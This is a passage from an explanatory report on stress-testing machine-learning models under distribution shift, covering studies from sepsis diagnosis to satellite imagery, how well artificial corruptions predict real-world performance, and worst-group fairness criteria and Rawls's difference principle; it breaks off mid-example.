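Debiasing also lets the final estimate improve quickly with more data even when the second model improves slowly. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the final estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, even if the second model's error shrinks only slightly faster than n^(−1/3).

Small subpopulations still need a lot of data. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), the error bound for an estimated tail average is proportional to 1/α. For losses with finite variance, it is also proportional to 1/√n, so halving α requires four times as many cases to keep the same bound. The second model may also smooth over a small region of high loss and make the worst case look better than it is.

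### Warfarin doses and satellite photographs

Li and colleagues first applied the method to models that predict a patient's best warfarin dose. The best dose can differ between patients by a factor of ten, and a wrong one can have serious side effects. The data covered 4,788 patients whose doctors had found the dose by trial and error. Earlier work had shown that a simple linear model was as accurate on average as more complicated ones, but not whether it did worse for unusual patients.

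The comparison covered two linear models and two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. Subpopulations could depend on every recorded feature, including genes and other illnesses. The linear models did about as well as the others at every subpopulation size down to 5%, so these results give a hospital no reason to prefer a more complicated model. But all four models did badly on the worst 5% of patients, where the squared error was up to six times the average. That figure is based on few patients, since 5% of the whole dataset is only about 240.

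In the second experiment, Li and colleagues tested whether they could use the method to choose between models that look equally good. Four image classifiers sorted satellite photographs into 62 kinds of land use. On 11,483 photographs taken up to 2013, all four were right 59% to 61% of the time. The researchers estimated the worst-subpopulation loss, measured as cross-entropy, on these older photographs, then checked the models on 22,108 photographs from 2016 to 2018.

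| Model | Average loss, older photographs | Average loss, newer photographs | Accuracy, newer photographs | Accuracy, newer photographs of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 53% | 31% |

A tester choosing by average loss on the older photographs would have picked DenseNet IRM, which was the least accurate model on the newer ones. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest worst-subpopulation loss, by a margin that grew as α shrank, and it did best on the newer photographs by every measure in the table.

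This evidence is encouraging but limited. A tester who picked one of the four models at random would have a one-in-four chance of choosing the best. CLIP WiSE-FT also builds on a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and earlier studies had already found such models unusually robust.

### Test orders and sepsis

Changing the mix of patients is only one way in which two hospitals can differ. They may treat similar patients but follow different routines. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester change a routine while keeping the patients the same. The tester sorts the variables into three sets:

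- **Immutable variables** keep their original distribution. In the sepsis study, these are the patients' demographics and whether they have the disease.
- **Mutable variables** can change. Here the only one is whether a doctor orders a certain laboratory test.
- **Dependent variables** are all the others, such as the test result. They keep their original relationship to the first two sets.

Among patients with the same immutable variables, the method uses only the mutable variables to select the share α with the highest expected loss. Because it takes the same share from every such group, the selected patients have the same age distribution and disease rate as the full set of patients. The dual formula still applies, with a separate threshold η for each combination of immutable variables. In one comparison with α = 60%, the ages of the selected patients changed substantially when all the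 features could change, but stayed the same when only test orders could.

Subbaswamy and colleagues studied models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. They evaluated the models on 10,000 held-out patients.

They then compared their estimate with the model's accuracy at a second hospital in the same network. Its patients were similar, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first hospital. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation had a 23% ordering rate when α was 0.39. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its accuracy there was close to the estimated worst case for α = 0.39, well within the 95% confidence interval.

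As α shrank, the link between having sepsis and getting the test weakened in the worst subpopulations. The model therefore does worse in hospitals where doctors test widely instead of selectively, and a developer could state this in a warning label. But doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. A second model, trained to be less sensitive to test orders, was significantly better only for subpopulations of 10% or less.

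One comparison between two related hospitals cannot show that the method works in general, and accuracy is a poor measure for a disease this rare. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate overall and in every worst case, because the method holds the rate of disease fixed. The model's higher accuracy than qSOFA, a simple warning score in common use, at every subpopulation size therefore means little. A tester should give a missed case of sepsis a much higher loss than a false alarm, or measure the two separately.

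The result describes a real change of routine only if the immutable variables include what doctors consider when they decide whether to order a test. Suppose doctors test patients who look unwell, but nobody records how the patients look. Selecting more patients who were tested then also selects sicker patients, and whoever runs the stress test can't tell which change made the model perform worse.

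### A dispute about debiasing

Li and colleagues argue that the estimator in the sepsis study is not properly debiased. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the second model and the threshold η on one part of the data, then insert them into the formula on another part. Li and colleagues instead find η by minimising the formula on the final part. They say that the earlier proof is wrong about how errors in η affect the result, and that it applies a theorem about optimisation to an expression that involves no optimisation.

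The objection is more convincing against the proof than against the estimator. The dual formula has its minimum at the correct threshold η, so a small error in η hardly changes the result. In the weather example, any η from 5% to 12% gives exactly 19%. If the predicted losses are right, the correction term is also zero on average, whatever the threshold. This suggests that the main errors cancel in the earlier estimator too, and that the two methods would give similar answers on large datasets. If the proof fails, the confidence intervals in the sepsis study lack their stated justification, even if they are roughly right.

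### Worst cases that could never happen

Limiting the size of a change does not by itself keep the worst case realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) shows this with a simple example of laboratory testing. Half the patients are sick. Doctors test 73% of the sick patients and 27% of the healthy ones, and the diagnostic model is right 75% of the time.

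With 1,000 sick and 1,000 healthy patients and an α of 25%, the method must select 250 patients from each group. It can take all 250 healthy patients from the 270 who had a test, and all 250 sick patients from the 270 who did not. The worst subpopulation therefore describes a hospital where every healthy patient gets a test and no sick patient does. No hospital works this way, but the same thing happens at any α below 27%, and a tester might well consider a quarter of the patients a modest choice.

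Thams and colleagues instead describe each change with a few adjustable numbers. Suppose a doctor orders a test with probability p, and the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. The tester adds a number δ₀ to the log-odds for all patients and a further δ₁ for sick patients only, and searches within set limits for the values that make the model perform worst. The tester then shows this worst case to someone who knows hospitals, and tightens the limits if that person finds it unrealistic.

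| Allowed changes | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any δ₀ and δ₁ | Tests for all healthy patients and no sick ones | 16% |
| Any δ₀, but δ₁ between −1 and 1 | No tests at all | 50% |
| δ₀ between −1.05 and 1.05, and δ₁ = 0 | Tests for 49% of sick and 11% of healthy patients | 69% |

With no tests, the model calls everyone healthy and is correct for half of them. The limit on δ₀ in the last row keeps the overall testing rate from falling by more than 20 percentage points. The resulting shift is the most plausible of the three, and it lowers accuracy by only 6 points.

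The tester can estimate the loss after a change by reweighting the existing patients, as in importance sampling. In the last row, the share of sick patients who have no test rises from 27% to 51%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.9, and each sick patient with a test gets a weight of 0.67.

Searching for the worst change with these weighted estimates can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because the search tends to pick changes whose estimates are low partly by chance. Thams and colleagues tested a model that predicts gender from computer-generated faces, and let 31 numbers vary, such as the log-odds that an older woman is bald. The model's original accuracy was 91.2%. When they searched for the change with the lowest estimated accuracy, the estimate averaged 82.1%, but the actual accuracy was 88.9%.

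They got better results by approximating the loss with a quadratic function, based on its slope and curvature at the original distribution. The changes found this way lowered the actual accuracy to 87.4%, and finding them took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. For much larger changes, the approximation estimated the loss poorly but was still useful for choosing a change. At five times the original limit, it predicted 46.6% accuracy for the changes it found, but the actual accuracy was 64.8%. Reweighting gave 62.5% for the same changes. A tester should therefore use one method to find the worst change and a different method, or fresh data, to measure its effect.

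Limiting the allowed set by a minimum share requires little understanding of how the setting might change, and can reveal a weakness that nobody thought of. Limiting it by bounds on δ₀ and δ₁ gives realistic results, but only for the changes the tester has described. Thams and colleagues call the approaches complementary, and warn that a worst case over the wrong changes can create false confidence.

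### Moving the data instead of reweighting them

In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) change the cases themselves, whereas the two previous approaches only alter how much each existing case counts. They measure the size of a change with a version of the Wasserstein distance based on the smallest average squared distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into another.

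Suppose a tester wants to raise the average age of 100 people by 5 years, and measures the size of a change by squaring each person's change in age and averaging the results. Adding 5 years to everyone gives 5² = 25. Adding 50 years to ten people also raises the average by 5, but gives 0.1 × 50² = 250. Monteiro and Loubes prove that the smallest change by this measure adds the same amount to everyone. They apply the same rule to photographs by adding the same brightness to every pixel.

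The tester specifies the new average, and Monteiro and Loubes's program finds the smallest change that produces it rather than the most damaging one, so their test bench is not a worst-case search. Because the altered cases have no known right answers, they report how many predictions change, not how many are wrong. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, altering age or years of education changed nearly 10% of predictions. Many of those new predictions may be correct, because people with more education tend to earn more.

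In a test with small photographs of clothing, brightening the photographs changed almost 20% of a classifier's predictions. A brighter picture of a sandal still shows a sandal, so the correct answers are known as long as the pictures stay readable. The classifier was already wrong on 9% of the original photographs, which can account for at most 9 of the almost 20 percentage points. At least a tenth of all the photographs must have gone from right to wrong.

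The smallest change may not be realistic. Raising a person's age without changing their marital status or working hours can produce people who are unlikely to exist. The strongest settings are also extreme, since they raise the average age to the original 95th percentile.

### The worst change for decisions

The change in population or setting that hurts a model's predictions most may do little harm to the decisions based on them. Suppose a hospital has 20 beds for 100 patients and gives the beds to those with the highest predicted risk. If the model overestimates every patient's risk by the same amount, its predictions are wrong but the same 20 people get beds. A much smaller error can matter more if it swaps the patients ranked 20th and 21st, because that changes who gets the last bed.

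*Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift* (Ren, Byun and Wilder, 2024) gives the example of an emergency room with two types of patient. Outcomes for the first type are hard to predict, but these patients almost never need intensive treatment. Outcomes for the second type are easier to predict, but some of these patients need the treatment badly and others do not. A search for the highest prediction error would fill the emergency room with patients of the first type, for whom almost any decision is fine, but the difficult days are those with many patients of the second type.

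They therefore replace prediction error with decision loss, which measures how much worse the chosen allocation is than the best one possible. This loss depends on which other patients are present, so the tester can't compute it one patient at a time. Patients who arrive on the same day also tend to be alike, for example during an outbreak of respiratory illness. Ren and colleagues allow changes both in how common each kind of day is and in the mix of patients within a day.

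They tested the idea on US census data, treating each state as one "day". In one task, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and an agency used the predictions to give a limited number of people a benefit. On average, the change that caused the most prediction errors caused only 14% as much decision loss as the worst change for decisions, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have greatly underestimated the risk.

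Even the higher figure is only the worst case the search found, and a worse one may exist. On problems small enough for a standard optimisation program, the researchers' search usually reached more than 80% of that program's result, and always more than 60%. Each search also covers only one decision rule. Replacing a fixed number of benefits with a budget in which people cost different amounts can change which population is worst, so the tester has to repeat the search when the rule changes.

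### Situations missing from the data

Reweighting can make a rare situation count for more, but it cannot add one that is missing from the data. If the road-sign data contain no sandstorms, no choice of α will show how the detector behaves in one. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of using emergency-department data to evaluate a model for intensive care, where some events occur that cannot occur in an emergency department. Even if 3 of 10,000 scenes show a sandstorm and the tester counts each five times, the estimated miss rate in sandstorms still depends on only those three scenes.

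Reweighting also assumes that the loss within each group stays the same. The weather example uses a 40% miss rate for snow everywhere, but the rate could be higher in a region with heavier snow or smaller signs. Duchi and colleagues discuss this problem in predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. People charged with the same crime may reoffend at different rates depending on their income or where they live, and the data may not record either. Duchi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the loss that allows for such hidden differences, but the bound becomes looser as the assumed influence of the hidden factors grows.

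Before calculating a worst case, the tester should list the conditions expected in use and count the cases of each in the data. For conditions with few or no cases, the tester has to collect new data or build a simulation. Until then, the tester should report those conditions as untested alongside the worst case.

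## Checking whether a stress test predicts performance in use

The model with the best stress-test result may not perform best in use. For example, a road-sign detector can cope with simulated snow and still miss signs in real snow. A developer can check for this by comparing stress-test results with results on real data from changed conditions, as Subbaswamy and colleagues did using data from a second hospital.

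### Fifty copies of one classifier

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. They tested each model on ordinary photographs, on the heaviest corruptions in ImageNet-C, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, from varied angles.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
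|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Among fifty draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are usually about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That gap is about 11 points of accuracy on pixelated photographs but only half a point on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which models were most accurate on pixelated ones, and models that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another.

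The seed mattered much less on ObjectNet, although the differences were still larger than chance would explain. Choosing the model that did best under pixelation could therefore have gained only about half a point over the average model on ObjectNet's real photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues studied models that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Ten models differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the researchers also tested the models on a fifth. Their performance varied more on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. The fifth camera supplied only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the small sample does not easily explain the greater variation (p = 0.007). The probabilities from two of the models were about equally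 trustworthy on the four familiar cameras, but clearly not on the fifth. A clinic with that camera could get different risk estimates from two models that the developer considered equivalent.

Performance in one population can also be a poor predictor of performance in another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among near-duplicate genetic markers. All did about equally well on British patients, but their results on other patients varied widely. The rank correlation between the models' results on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

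### Artificial and natural changes

These experiments do not settle how well stress tests predict performance in use. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined that link by testing 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. These included artificial conditions, such as added noise, simulated fog and adversarial changes, and natural ones, which used unaltered photographs that people had collected in a different way.

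More accurate models tend to do better on every test, which can make unrelated tests look related. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as

accuracy on the changed data − accuracy expected from the ordinary test score.

The expected accuracy comes from a trend line through 78 models trained without special measures for robustness. Suppose the line predicts 64% on new photographs for a model that scores 76% on ordinary ones. If the model actually scores 66%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

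One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure used for ImageNet's original test set. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. In 2020, then, robustness to artificial changes transferred little to natural ones. Training on much larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, but even in the best case it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

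For models without special measures, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. This is consistent with the results for the fifty copies of ResNet-50. The 78 models ranged from old and weak to new and strong, so their ordinary accuracy varied widely. The fifty copies had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so it could predict almost none of the differences between them.

A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), found a closer link between performance under artificial changes and performance under natural ones. It tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or car, and compared their results under 15 artificial corruptions with their results on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

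| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The brightness result is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes a picture lighter. Each model's worst score across the 15 corruptions predicted real performance slightly better than its average score, which is encouraging for worst-case testing.

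But Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, without the correction for ordinary accuracy that Taori and colleagues used. A generally better model scores higher in both artificial and real fog, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Before relying on an artificial test, a tester should check that it predicts real performance better than accuracy on clean pictures does.

### Adversarial training under natural shift

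Adversarial training on small input changes has had mixed effects under natural shift. Taori and colleagues tested models on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they had lost ordinary accuracy, and the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the changed frames than the same network without the training. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained model with an added noise-removal step was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

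Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a reason why adversarial training can do harm. Their twenty adversarially trained models did worse on ObjectNet than their lower ordinary accuracy would explain, but not on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect an object and its background alike.

The difference comes from the backgrounds. Suppose an attacker can change an image only by a limited total amount. If a classifier recognises boats only by their shape, the attacker can apply all of that change to the boat. If the classifier also uses the water, the attacker has to divide the change between the two, so training against such attacks encourages the classifier to rely on the background. It is then more likely to fail on a photo of a boat in a garage. In a test that placed objects on random backgrounds, one adversarially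 trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary one.

The effect is weaker when the training limits how much any single pixel can change, because the attacker can then alter the background without having to alter the rest of the image less. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) shows that such training can even reduce reliance on a misleading feature when that feature is only moderately correlated with the right answer, or when the genuine feature is easier to learn. The evidence comes from simple linear classifiers and artificial data, so the result may not hold for large image models.

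The trade-off can be large on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on five sets of small images. On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on clean images but raised it from 24.9% to 45.8% on corrupted ones. On retinal scans, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.6% on clean images and rose from 27.7% to 60.9% on corrupted ones. Adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five sets. All the corruptions were artificial, such as blur and noise, and the researchers left images from other hospitals to later work. Given the ObjectNet results, the gain may not carry over to a hospital's own images.

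### Redrawing an X-ray as if from another scanner

A more realistic artificial change may predict the field better. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a causal generative model, which produces images according to stated assumptions about what affects their appearance. Here the assumed causes are the type of scanner and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. The test has four steps:

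1. Train the generative model on images labelled with scanner and sex, but not with disease.
2. Give it a patient's X-ray and let it compute a set of numbers that describe what is particular to that image, such as the patient's anatomy.
3. Keep those numbers, change the scanner label, and generate a new image. It should show the same patient as another scanner would have recorded them.
4. Run the disease classifier on the new images, and compare the change in its performance with the change on real images from the other scanner.

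For the scanner test, Stammel and colleagues trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, nine on images from each of two scanners, using three network designs and three random seeds. They matched the real images to the original test set by age group and share of pneumonia cases, so that a different mix of patients would not distort the comparison. They also tried five simple changes, including blur, sharpening and higher contrast.

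| Change | Correlation with real change, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple change | Redrawn images predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, chest X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both together, chest X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | Lower | 96% |

The scanner test ranks classifiers less well than its correlation of 0.93 suggests. Performance fell when classifiers moved to one scanner and rose when they moved to the other. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was only 0.49, where τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, 81 of which combine classifiers trained on different scanners. If all nine classifiers in one group got worse and all nine in the other improved, predicting the direction correctly is enough to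 order those 81 pairs. Guessing the order of the other 72 would then give an average rank correlation of 81/153 = 0.53. The redrawn images therefore seem to predict which change of scanner does harm, but perhaps not which classifier it harms most. The rank correlation for sex was higher, at 0.70, even though the method sometimes got the direction wrong.

The method's predictions of how much performance would change also varied in accuracy. Stammel and colleagues measured performance on chest X-rays by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the classifier ranks images with pneumonia above the rest. For the scanner where performance fell, the prediction was off by 0.017 on average, compared with at least 0.041 for the simple changes. For the other scanner, the error was 0.032, and plain blurring did about as well. On mammograms, the method tended to underestimate the drop,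 most clearly for an older scanner, the Senograph 2000D.

The generative model had trained on images from the target scanners, but not on images of the test patients. A hospital could therefore use the method for a scanner that has already produced many images without diagnoses, but not for a scanner model that nobody has used yet. The 18 results are not independent, because the classifiers share network designs, training procedures and test patients, so Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests. The matched sets of real scanner images contained only 121 and 153 pneumonia cases, so the estimates of the real changes are uncertain too. Each simple change had one fixed strength, and better-chosen strengths might have narrowed the gap.

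### Estimating performance after release

After release, a developer can compare the stress test's results with performance in actual use, but the correct answers needed to measure that performance may arrive late. For example, a lender learns only after months whether a borrower defaults. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate current performance by reproducing the observed changes in older data with known outcomes.

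A change in the population and a fault in the data can look the same. Suppose a music service has 1,000 subscribers, 800 active and 200 inactive. Normally 5% of the active subscribers and 50% of the inactive ones cancel. A model predicts that everyone without recorded activity will cancel. One month, the number of subscribers without recorded activity rises from 200 to 600.

- If 400 people really stopped listening and now cancel as often as other inactive subscribers, 300 of the 600 predictions are right, or 50%.
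- If a software fault lost the records of 400 active people, only 20 of them cancel, along with 100 of the 200 who are really inactive. Just 120 predictions are right, or 20%.

Reweighting older cases to match the new records gives the right answer in the first situation and the wrong one in the second. Leest and colleagues treat the two kinds of change separately:

1. Use the system's logs to find faults, such as how often the program failed to look up a customer's profile.
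2. Introduce the same faults into the older cases at the same rate.
3. Reweight the older cases to match current customers, using only data that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.
5. Repeat the test with one fault removed, to estimate how much a repair would help.

In tests on subscription data with simulated missing values, accuracy estimates based on the assumption of unchanged performance were off by an average of 13.5 points. Standard reweighting reduced the average error to 4.9 points, and the combined method reduced it to 3.0. The combined method was usually the most accurate, though not for every dataset and measure.

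It also showed, in a simulated twelve-week case, that the most obvious fault may not be the most harmful. In week 6, profile lookups failed for many customers, but repairing an error in the payment data would have helped more. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. Like other reweighting methods, theirs cannot detect a change in behaviour that does not appear in the unaffected data. The experiments also used simulated faults and assumed that engineers had identified them correctly, which is harder to do in a real system.

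### A procedure for checking the test

Before designing the stress test, the tester should set aside at least one real dataset from changed conditions, such as another hospital, camera or season. The tester then runs several models through the stress test, records the predicted change in performance for each, and only afterwards measures the actual change on the real data. Each kind of changed condition needs its own check, since tests with artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, but tests with artificial fog did not predict performance in real fog.

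Suppose a developer tests four road-sign detectors this way. The numbers are the increase in the share of signs missed, compared with clear weather.

| Detector | Increase in simulated snow | Increase in real snow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 3 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 5 points | 13 points |
| 4 | 6 points | 14 points |

- **Direction:** the simulation correctly predicts that all four get worse.
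- **Rank:** it puts them in the right order, which would happen by chance once in 24 times.
- **Size:** the real increase is 2.3 to 3 times the predicted one.

The correlation is 0.99, but correlation doesn't measure how far the simulated increases are from the real ones. If the developer accepts an increase of at most 10 points, all four detectors pass in simulated snow, but two fail in real snow. The developer could use this simulation to choose a detector, but not to decide whether the chosen one is good enough to release.

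The real dataset has to be large enough to measure the change. With 400 signs and a miss rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. Testing every detector on the same pictures makes comparisons between them more precise.

Testers should distrust a severity level chosen for convenience. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong, which has little to do with how dense fog gets on real roads. The same level can also affect accuracy very differently depending on the corruption. At level 5, ResNet-50's accuracy was 60.7% under changed brightness but only 9.1% under changed contrast. Testers can instead set the density of simulated fog from visibility records for the roads where the system will run, then try several levels and see whether the ranking of the models changes. If they adjust the severity until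 the predictions match the real dataset, that match is no longer evidence that the stress test predicts performance, and they need a second real dataset to check it.

When outcomes from actual use arrive, the tester should check the data for faults and then repeat the comparison. For example, suppose a software update scrambles the camera's colours in the first week of snow. The detector may then miss far more signs than the simulation predicted, even if the simulation represents snow well.

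## Testing for the worst-off group, and what that says about fairness

A stress test can correctly predict a system's overall performance in use without showing which people its errors will affect. To find out, the tester sorts the results by group, as in a stratified test, and reports the worst-group error, which is the highest error rate among the groups on a stated list. For the road-sign detector, the groups are kinds of weather, and the worst-group error measures reliability. It also measures fairness when the groups are patients of different ethnic backgrounds or borrowers of different ages, because it shows how often the system is wrong for the people it serves worst.

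A system can be reliable but unfair, or the reverse. If the test allows an error rate of up to 10% in any group, a model that errs on 1% of one group and 8% of another passes, though many people would call it unfair. A model that errs on 30% of every group treats the groups alike but fails the test.

Fairness also depends on the kind of error. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that a medical model can be equally accurate for two groups even if its errors are missed cases in one group and false alarms in the other. The first group then gets too little treatment and the second too much. A fairness test therefore usually needs to measure the two error rates separately.

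### Lowest average, equal or lowest worst-group error

Suppose a developer can choose among three models for a population of 1,000 people, with 800 in a majority group and 200 in a minority group.

| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Errors per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 5.6% | 32 + 24 = 56 |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 96 + 24 = 120 |
| C | 5% | 9% | 5.8% | 40 + 18 = 58 |

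A developer who wants the lowest average error would choose model A, one who wants equal error rates across groups (parity) would choose B, and one who wants the lowest worst-group error would choose C. Compared with A, model C makes eight more errors in the majority and six fewer in the minority. Model B makes 64 more errors than A in the majority without reducing errors in the minority.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that this result is general. If some available model has the same error rate g for every group, the model with the lowest worst-group error has an error rate of at most g for every group, because the equal-error model was one of the candidates. No group is therefore worse off than under equal errors. In practice, training may not find the best model, especially for classifiers, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

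A low worst-group error also limits inequality, because the gap in error rates between any two groups cannot exceed the worst group's error rate (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Alpha and Prejudice*). For model C, the limit is 9 points and the actual gap is 4.

The criterion depends only on the error of the worst-off group. It rates a model with group errors of 9%, 8% and 8% the same as one with 9%, 5% and 3%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimising the second-highest error next, then the third-highest, and so on.

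Choosing the model with the lowest worst-group error can also add many errors in one group to prevent very few in another. A fourth model with errors of 8.8% and 8.9% would beat C, although it makes about 30 more errors per 1,000 people in the majority and prevents one minority error in every 5,000 people. Diana and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the developer sets a maximum error for every group and picks the model with the lowest average error among those that meet it. The developer would then pick C over the fourth model if the maximum were 10%, and A if it were 12%.

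### Rawls's difference principle

Many researchers justify the worst-group criterion by citing the political philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle accepts social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) notes that Rawls uses equal division as the benchmark. If model B is the equal division, moving to A helps only the majority, while moving to C helps both groups. The principle therefore favours C, even though its error rates are unequal.

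Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, apply the principle by treating accuracy as a resource that a model distributes. They borrow Rawls's claim that such an arrangement is stable because minorities have reason to accept it. In their setting, people who get bad results stop using a service and no longer supply data to it:

users next round = current users × share who stay + new users.

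If each group gains 1,000 new users per round and loses a share of its existing users equal to its error rate, a group with a constant 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and one with a constant 20% error rate settles at 5,000. Retraining the model on current users then gives the second group half as much weight as the first, which may raise its error rate further.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups of equal size. Ordinary training served both well at first, but random differences grew, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from one group was left. Training that emphasised high losses kept accuracy at about 80%.

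The researchers also built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers copied tweets using these systems and rated the experience, and the researchers used the ratings to simulate later rounds. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Results for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers assigned the tweets, so workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and nobody left a real service.

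Critics object that Rawls wrote about something much larger than a classifier. The Prindle Institute (2026) points out that his idea of fairness concerns the basic structure of society, which includes the constitution, the courts, property, the economy and the family. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, raises the related problem that systems that each satisfy the difference principle may not satisfy it together. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, also argues that applying the principle locally does not make a society fair.

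For example, a city might use one model for housing and another for benefits, with each making one equally important decision about every resident. The table gives errors per 100 residents.

| Choice of models | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Housing model 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Housing model 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Benefits model 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Benefits model 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Both systems, lowest worst-group error in each | 18 | 18 |
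| Both systems, the other two models | 12 | 12 |

Each department follows the criterion, and both groups end up with 50% more errors than they needed to have.

The group with the highest error rate may also not be the least advantaged. A model that predicts income could do worst on the very rich, who are not the group Rawls was concerned about. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is open to other criticisms of Rawls, such as the objection that he is extremely averse to risk, but do not try to settle them. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, object that many fairness criteria are only loosely linked to moral philosophy, which makes it hard to tell when to use them.

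These objections are good reasons not to conclude that a model is just from its low worst-group error. They don't justify choosing model B over C, because C makes fewer errors for both groups, which is enough to prefer it without relying on Rawls.

### Levelling down

Mittelstadt and colleagues call what happens in model B "levelling down", achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 100 future cancers and the system flags 90 in white patients and 75 in Black patients.

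1. The developer relabels the least certain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk". The system now flags 82 of their cancers, at the price of more false alarms. Going further would cause more false alarms than the clinic can accept.
2. To close the remaining gap, the developer relabels some white patients as "low risk", until the system flags only 82 of their cancers too.

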